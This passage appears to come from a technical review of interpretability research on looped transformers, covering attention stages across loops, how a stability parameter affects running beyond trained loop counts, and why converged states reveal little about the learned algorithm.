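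Blayney and colleagues also examined how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In ordinary language models, this changes with depth in characteristic stages. In all the looped models except Huginn, each loop went through much the same stages as a whole ordinary model, or as the layers from which the loop came. An analyst can therefore apply some knowledge of ordinary models to these looped ones, but two layers with the same spread could still attend to different tokens for different reasons.

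A controlled experiment showed that stability affects how well a model handles more loops than it was trained on. The researchers trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ set how much of the state carried over from one loop to the next, as the slope does in $0.5x + e$. Training used at most 16 loops. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model kept its stages and perplexity when run for more than 16 loops. With $\rho = 1$, its activations kept growing, its stages drifted and its predictions became worse.

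*SMELT* examines what a second pass adds. The two passes largely selected the same experts and attended to the same tokens, but the second made larger changes in similar directions, so it mostly amplified the first. It also shifted some attention from the first tokens of the text, which transformers tend to attend to regardless of content, to more relevant ones.

An analyst can fairly easily establish that these models converge, but convergence reveals little about the algorithm. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) notes that once a model has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and every later loop looks the same, however the model got there. The paper's 64 small looped transformers all solved their training tasks perfectly. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 10% to 95%.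 Measurements taken after the models had settled did not distinguish those that did well on longer inputs from those that did badly, so an analyst looking for the algorithm has to study the earlier loops, while the state is still changing.
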